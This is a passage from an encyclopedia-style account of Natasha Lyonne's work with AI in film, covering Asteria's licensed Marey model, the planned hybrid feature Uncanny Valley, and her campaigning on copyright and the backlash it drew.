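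The claim also applies only to Marey's training data, not to the other software Asteria uses. Topaz Labs, which sells AI tools for enhancing video, says Trillo used its software on *A Love Letter to LA* and on *Etherea*, another short. Sharpening a finished picture is a much smaller job than generating one, but the tools used for it may not be "clean" even if the video model is. The component that interprets written prompts may not be "clean" either, since developers of video models often use one made by someone else. In its release, Moonvalley discussed only the video.

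It is also unclear how much *A Love Letter to LA* relied on Marey. The Verge describes Marey as the base for Asteria's project models and gives the short as an example. But the film was out by 7 March 2025, the month Barmack says Marey launched, so the team must have done most of the work while Marey was still in development. A LoRA trained on licensed drawings still depends on the data used to train the large model beneath it, so the drawings' licences alone don't show whether the whole system was "clean".

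Lyonne made broader claims at *Fortune*'s conference in December 2025, where she called having the model "a pretty revolutionary act" and described it as the basis for everything Asteria works on. Mooser has made a more commercial case, telling Barmack that a "commercially safe" model is the company's "moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Studios worried about being sued have a reason to pay for Marey even if they don't care how artists are treated.

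Many people in Hollywood object to AI because it may take their jobs, a concern that licensing can't address. Mooser lists in-betweening and clean-up, traditionally junior animators' work, among Asteria's uses for its model. He also argues that cheaper production will lead to films that no studio would otherwise have made, in which case Asteria would create some jobs too. Asteria has not yet released enough work to show which effect is larger.

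### Uncanny Valley

In April 2025, Asteria announced *Uncanny Valley*, Lyonne's first feature film as a director. She wrote it with Brit Marling, who co-created and starred in the Netflix series *The OA*, and both plan to act in it. TheWrap's *Natasha Lyonne’s Feature Directorial Debut Will Be a ‘Hybrid’ AI Movie* calls it a hybrid film, meaning it combines live-action shooting with AI-generated images. Film Stories' *Natasha Lyonne responds to backlash over her film which uses AI* reports that the announcement provoked a backlash, which Lyonne said turned her into "some weird Darth Vader character".

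The film follows Mila, a teenage girl in a parallel present who loses her grip on reality because of a hugely popular augmented-reality game. Such games place computer images over the player's view of the real world. TheWrap attributes her trouble to a glitch in the game. The title refers to the unease people feel at an artificial figure that is almost human. The makers have not said which parts Lyonne and Marling will play.

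The third main collaborator is Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality. According to The A.V. Club, Lanier worked with Lyonne and Marling on a program that blends elements of a game with live action. Lyonne described the collaboration by asking people to imagine Dianne Wiest and Diane Keaton taking a trip through *The Matrix*.

Asteria plans to use Marey for part of the film. The Verge reported in *Natasha Lyonne to direct and star in a new sci-fi film* that the studio was developing the film's "more fantastical visuals", and Film Stories guessed that these would be the game sequences. This would suit the story, since audiences expect a game world to look artificial. Gerut adds that the film reportedly has no AI actors.

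Marling cited cost as her reason for using AI, saying she hoped it would let filmmakers tell ambitious science-fiction stories "on budgets that allow for real innovation". No one has published a budget for *Uncanny Valley*, so Asteria's expected savings are unknown.

*Etherea* is probably the closest thing to a small-scale test of the method. Trillo's team filmed dancers, then turned them into abstract, cloud-like figures using custom AI models and depth data, which records how far each part of a scene is from the camera. A feature with dialogue is much harder because its characters and settings have to stay recognisable from shot to shot for well over an hour.

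*Uncanny Valley* had no release date when Asteria announced it. In December 2025, Gerut wrote that Lyonne was directing the film, but Fortune reported the same month that she had not yet used AI to help make a film or series. Asteria had used AI only in smaller ways, such as developing renderings. The two reports suggest that the film was still in preparation, and it seems to have been so in late 2026, with no published release date. Moonvalley's merger with Reka has added some uncertainty about the model the film is supposed to use.

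Fortune's statement needs qualifying because Lyonne had already helped produce a short made partly with AI, although she had not directed one. Asteria had announced the film, *All Heart*, two months earlier, with Lyonne as executive producer. It is about a father who visits a young man connected to his late daughter, and was directed by Michael Govier and Will McCormack, who had won an Oscar for an earlier animated short. Bielec says that his team trained models on Jimmy Thompson's illustrations to generate more material in the same style, and that the film qualified for Academy Award consideration.

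She also plays Kaboom, a chaotic magical creature loose in New York, in a ten-minute animated film. Animation Magazine reported that the filmmakers were using generative technology from Asteria and Moonvalley alongside other methods.

### 2034

Lyonne's other feature-film credit connected with AI is a story credit on *2034*, a Netflix thriller about the technology. The film's director, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, wrote the script with Kieran Fitzgerald, and the two share the story credit with Lyonne, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt’s AI Thriller Lands at Netflix*. The production company is T-Street, run by Ram Bergman and *Poker Face* creator Rian Johnson. Asteria is not among the announced producers.

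Rachel McAdams plays the lead. Production List (2026) says that filming began in Belgrade on 4 May 2026 and was due to finish in July, and that the film takes a critical look at AI in the near future. In June, Dark Horizons' *Five More Join Gordon-Levitt’s AI Thriller “2034”* reported that Toni Collette and Alfre Woodard had joined the cast and that *2034* was still a working title. The makers have kept the plot secret, so Lyonne's contribution to it is not yet clear.

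## Campaigning on AI and copyright, and the criticism it met

In March 2025, a month before Asteria announced *Uncanny Valley*, Lyonne helped organise an open letter asking the US government not to weaken copyright for the benefit of AI companies. More than 400 people in film, television and music signed it.

### The letter to the White House

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google sent theirs shortly before the 15 March deadline, and both wanted developers to be free to train models on copyrighted works without the owners' permission. TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump* reported OpenAI's argument that looser rules would promote "the freedom to learn", protect national security and strengthen America's lead over China.

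Google relied on fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some uses of a copyrighted work without the owner's consent. MediaPost's *Hollywood Responds To Google, OpenAI Challenges To Copyright Laws* quotes Google's argument that fair use and similar exceptions spare developers "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data owners.

The signatories replied in *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, arguing that weaker copyright would threaten jobs in arts and entertainment and American cultural influence abroad. Arts and entertainment support more than 2.3 million American jobs and over $229 billion a year in wages. The signatories also argued that every industry that produces knowledge would be affected, because if companies may train on anything, scientists, architects, engineers, doctors and software developers also lose control over what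 they create.

The signatories also argued that the companies did not need an exemption. They put Google's value at $2 trillion and OpenAI's at over $157 billion, and said both could negotiate licences "just as every other industry does". They rejected the security argument, writing that access to America's films, writing and music "is not a matter of national security". They asked only that the Action Plan uphold existing copyright law.

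The signatories' argument was weakest on existing law. They treated it as settled that developers need a licence for training, but Google argued that fair use, which is also existing law, already covers it. Their argument about licensing was stronger. Moonvalley said it had obtained enough licensed footage to build Marey, which suggests that a developer can license its training data, at least for video. The much larger quantities of text used to train a chatbot may be harder to license.

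CBS News' *Hundreds of actors and Hollywood insiders sign open letter* counted more than 420 signatories and described the group as "led by" Lyonne. MediaPost reported that she and Mooser "spearheaded" sharing the letter with friends and colleagues over a weekend. Neither outlet named the letter's author.

The list of signatories fits MediaPost's version. It includes Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett and Guillermo del Toro, along with many people from Lyonne's career, such as Rian Johnson, Leslye Headland, Clea DuVall, Taylor Schilling and Uzo Aduba. Some are unusual names for a celebrity letter, such as the cinematographers Chris Teague and Jaron Presant and the production designer Judy Rhee, who all worked on episodes Lyonne directed.

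### Who stood to gain

Twelve of the signatories, including Lyonne and Mooser, listed Asteria as an affiliation, and another 11 listed Moonvalley. Moonvalley put Marey on general sale four months later. If the law required every developer to buy licences, Moonvalley's rivals would have to pay for them, as Moonvalley says it already has, and some might have to retrain their models. Mooser later called this advantage a "moat". The letter showed the signatories' affiliations but did not explain that some of the people promoting it had a licensed model to sell.

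The best reply is that Lyonne held this view before she had any known stake in an AI company. In 2023, a year before she became an adviser to Late Night Labs, she said that artists did not want to "give away our rights and free will of how to use it" to people who only wanted to work faster and cheaper. In the same remark, quoted by The A.V. Club, she compared AI to "the dark arts". BFI's *We need to proceed with great caution* (2023) records that she also discussed the risk of worker exploitation that year. She probably joined a studio that suited opinions she already held.

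Most of the other signatories had no visible connection to Moonvalley, and the argument for licensing doesn't depend on who makes it. But Lyonne's interest is a good reason to want independent evidence for her claims about Marey.

### What the government did next

The administration's Action Plan, published in July 2025, warned against "onerous regulation" but did not settle the copyright question. The White House took a position in March 2026, in legislative recommendations to Congress. According to a summary by the Recording Academy, the musicians' organisation behind the Grammys, the White House said that training on copyrighted material should count as fair use, as the companies had wanted, but acknowledged the opposing view and advised Congress to leave the decision to the courts.

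The White House also urged Congress to explore licensing systems that could let copyright owners negotiate payment from AI developers, and to protect people against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness. The Recording Academy called the approach a concession to creators because they can still sue.

Some members of Congress wanted to go further. A few days before the recommendations came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill stating that unauthorised training is not fair use. It would also let copyright owners obtain subpoenas to find out which works a developer had used. In February, Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis had introduced a separate bill on copyright labelling and AI reporting, which the Graphic Artists Guild (2026) endorsed.

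Meanwhile, copyright lawsuits about AI were still in the courts more than 18 months after the letter. Authors Alliance's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counted 59 American cases, 20 of them new that year, and noted a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic. On 29 October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief in the litigation against OpenAI.

The signatories had asked the government to leave the law alone, and so far it has. It is hard to give the letter much credit, because the White House adopted the companies' reading of fair use and many other groups were lobbying on both sides.

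### The Creators Coalition on AI

In December 2025 Lyonne became one of the 18 founders of the Creators Coalition on AI, which aims to influence how the entertainment industry adopts AI. In HITRECORD's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another founder, credited the idea to Daniel Kwan, co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Work had begun in the middle of the year, and downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam* reports that the organisers spent more than six months talking to Hollywood's unions, guilds, studios and agencies.

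The coalition launched with more than 500 signatories and four aims, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI*:

- transparency, consent and payment for the data and content that AI companies use
- protection for jobs, and planning for the ones that will change
- safeguards against misuse and deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people
- keeping human authorship in the creative process

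Hollywood's unions had already won some protections. After a 118-day strike in 2023, SAG-AFTRA secured rules on consent and pay when producers use a digital replica of a performer. But union contracts bind only the producers who sign them, not technology companies that train models on finished films. The coalition is an advisory body and cannot bind AI companies either. Gordon-Levitt said it could use public pressure, collective action, possibly lawsuits and eventually legislation, and admitted that the founders were "building the plane as we fly it".

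The coalition does not oppose AI itself. Gordon-Levitt said the threat came from the "unethical business practices" of big AI companies rather than from the technology, a position compatible with Lyonne co-founding an AI studio. The coalition's aim of protecting jobs fits Asteria less well than its aim concerning data, because the studio uses its model for some of an animator's work.

Since then, much of the coalition's visible work has been explaining itself and recruiting support. Gordon-Levitt and another founder, Janet Yang, presented it at a Sundance Institute forum, in Sundance Collab's session *Making of a Movement*. In June 2026, Ted Tremper gave the first of a planned series of quarterly public updates. Sundance Collab's *Exploring AI with the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI)* (2026) describes these updates as covering the coalition's current initiatives and next steps.

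Gordon-Levitt has since taken a harder line. *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls on Government to Shut Down and Regulate AI Companies* (Dodds, 2026) reported a September speech in which he said AI companies were operating in such a way that "the law should be shutting them down". That position goes well beyond the coalition's four aims, and there is no sign that the group or Lyonne has adopted it.

Another film-industry group besides the coalition is also addressing AI. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, revealed that the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute had been holding private meetings on AI since November 2023. In August 2026 their group published a framework that distinguishes tools under close human control from uses such as a machine-generated performance that replaces an actor. Asteria has long made much the same distinction when describing its own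 work.

### Lyonne's own position

Lyonne gave two speeches to technology audiences in late 2025. The first was at *Time* magazine's annual AI dinner, soon after OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2. SAG-AFTRA's leaders objected that OpenAI expected rights holders to opt out if they did not want their work used. TheWrap's *Natasha Lyonne Calls on Tech Leaders to ‘Responsibly Reassess’ Regulation* reports that she told the guests she was proud of Asteria's licensed model but "quite shocked" by how fast everything was moving. She complained of mass surveillance, data theft and the harm "data farming" does to working-class communities. She also said that society had "done away with all copyright law", an exaggeration given the dozens of copyright lawsuits.

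*Time* had also put Lyonne on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, Gerut notes. She had not yet released a film of her own made with AI, so the listing probably reflected the studio and her campaigning.

She was more specific at *Fortune*'s Brainstorm AI conference that December. Her main demand was that AI companies pay for the work they train on. She said companies that take films without permission or payment neglect everyone who worked on them, down to the drivers. She did not think it right to "rob freely under the auspices of acceleration or China", a direct answer to the argument OpenAI had made to the White House.

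Her second concern was who would lose work. Hinchliffe quotes her describing a division of "C-suite versus the rest" and naming the film crews' union IATSE and the Teamsters among those she worries about. She was much less troubled by Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that had alarmed many performers that autumn, and suggested the character might be a distraction or "a little fear tactic".

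Lyonne also asked why AI companies were trying to replace screenwriters instead of, for example, clearing plastic bottles from the oceans. She answered, "It's about cutting costs." The same criticism could also be made of Asteria, which promises ambitious films on independent budgets. Even if Asteria spends its savings on extra films, as Mooser expects, other studios can subscribe to Marey and make their usual films with fewer people.

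Lyonne does not think artists can avoid the problem by refusing to use AI. A musician may have made an album without it, she said, but "your marketing department did not". She would rather artists learn the tools thoroughly and help decide how to use them. "We need human beings in AI so that the tools don't run us," she told the audience, according to Fortune (2025). She said she was less interested in "raging against the machine" than in "building new houses, new seats at the table".

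### The backlash

Many of Lyonne's fans had already rejected that approach in the spring, when Asteria announced *Uncanny Valley*. The A.V. Club's *Natasha Lyonne addresses backlash to her AI "hybrid" movie* placed their anger in the context of mass layoffs, environmental damage and billionaires pushing AI into everything. Asteria's description of its model as "clean" made little difference to people with those objections.

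Lyonne answered in an interview with *Variety* that the film was "all about protecting artists and confronting this oncoming wave" and was not a "generative AI movie". According to *Variety*, it would use AI for things like set extensions, which add computer-made scenery beyond the edges of a real set. She found it "comedic that people misunderstand headlines so readily" and blamed poor reading comprehension, though she admitted the experience had been "scary".

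Blaming readers for expecting generative AI was unfair, because Asteria itself had announced a hybrid film powered by Marey. The A.V. Club noted the difference between a "hybrid film" and one that only extends its sets, and asked how generating scenery protects the designers, animators and crews who would normally create it. Lyonne's answer to *Variety* did not address this.

Lyonne drew a second round of criticism in June 2025 with a story about David Lynch, the director of *Mulholland Drive*, who had been her neighbour and had died that January. In a *Vulture* article about Hollywood's hidden use of AI, she recalled asking Lynch about the technology the year before. He picked up a pencil and told her that everyone has access to one, and that everyone with a phone would likewise be using AI. He said that what mattered was "how you use the pencil".

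The Daily Dot described a meme in which people mocked the story by inventing their own conversations, beginning with "Before David Lynch died". Cracked's *Here Are the Best Burns of Natasha Lyonne* collected some of the mockery and gave the main objection, that Lyonne was using a dead and much-loved director to defend a business she had co-founded.

Nobody else can confirm the conversation, but it is plausible. Cracked's *42 of the Funniest Burns from the Week of June 2, 2025* (2025) acknowledged that Lynch had publicly praised AI's potential before he died. As Lyonne told it, though, Lynch was predicting that everyone will use AI more than endorsing any particular use, let alone Asteria. Comparing AI to a pencil also leaves out the issue she campaigns on, because making a pencil doesn't require copying millions of other people's drawings.

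Lyonne probably took more than her share of the criticism because she was open about what she was doing. TheWrap's *AI Is Still a Dirty Word in Hollywood. That’s the Problem* noted that Darren Aronofsky had launched an AI studio with Google DeepMind that May, and quoted an unnamed executive as saying other well-known people were using the technology but kept quiet for fear of a similar reaction.

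In her broader defence to *Vulture*, Lyonne said she wanted to establish an "artist-first idea" before the industry settled on something worse. "I'm not trying to run a tech company," she said, in remarks that Far Out's *Natasha Lyonne reveals David Lynch was a supporter of AI* also reported. She described herself as a filmmaker who did not want "the tech people deciding the future of the medium". The following month, Moonvalley called Asteria its own studio.
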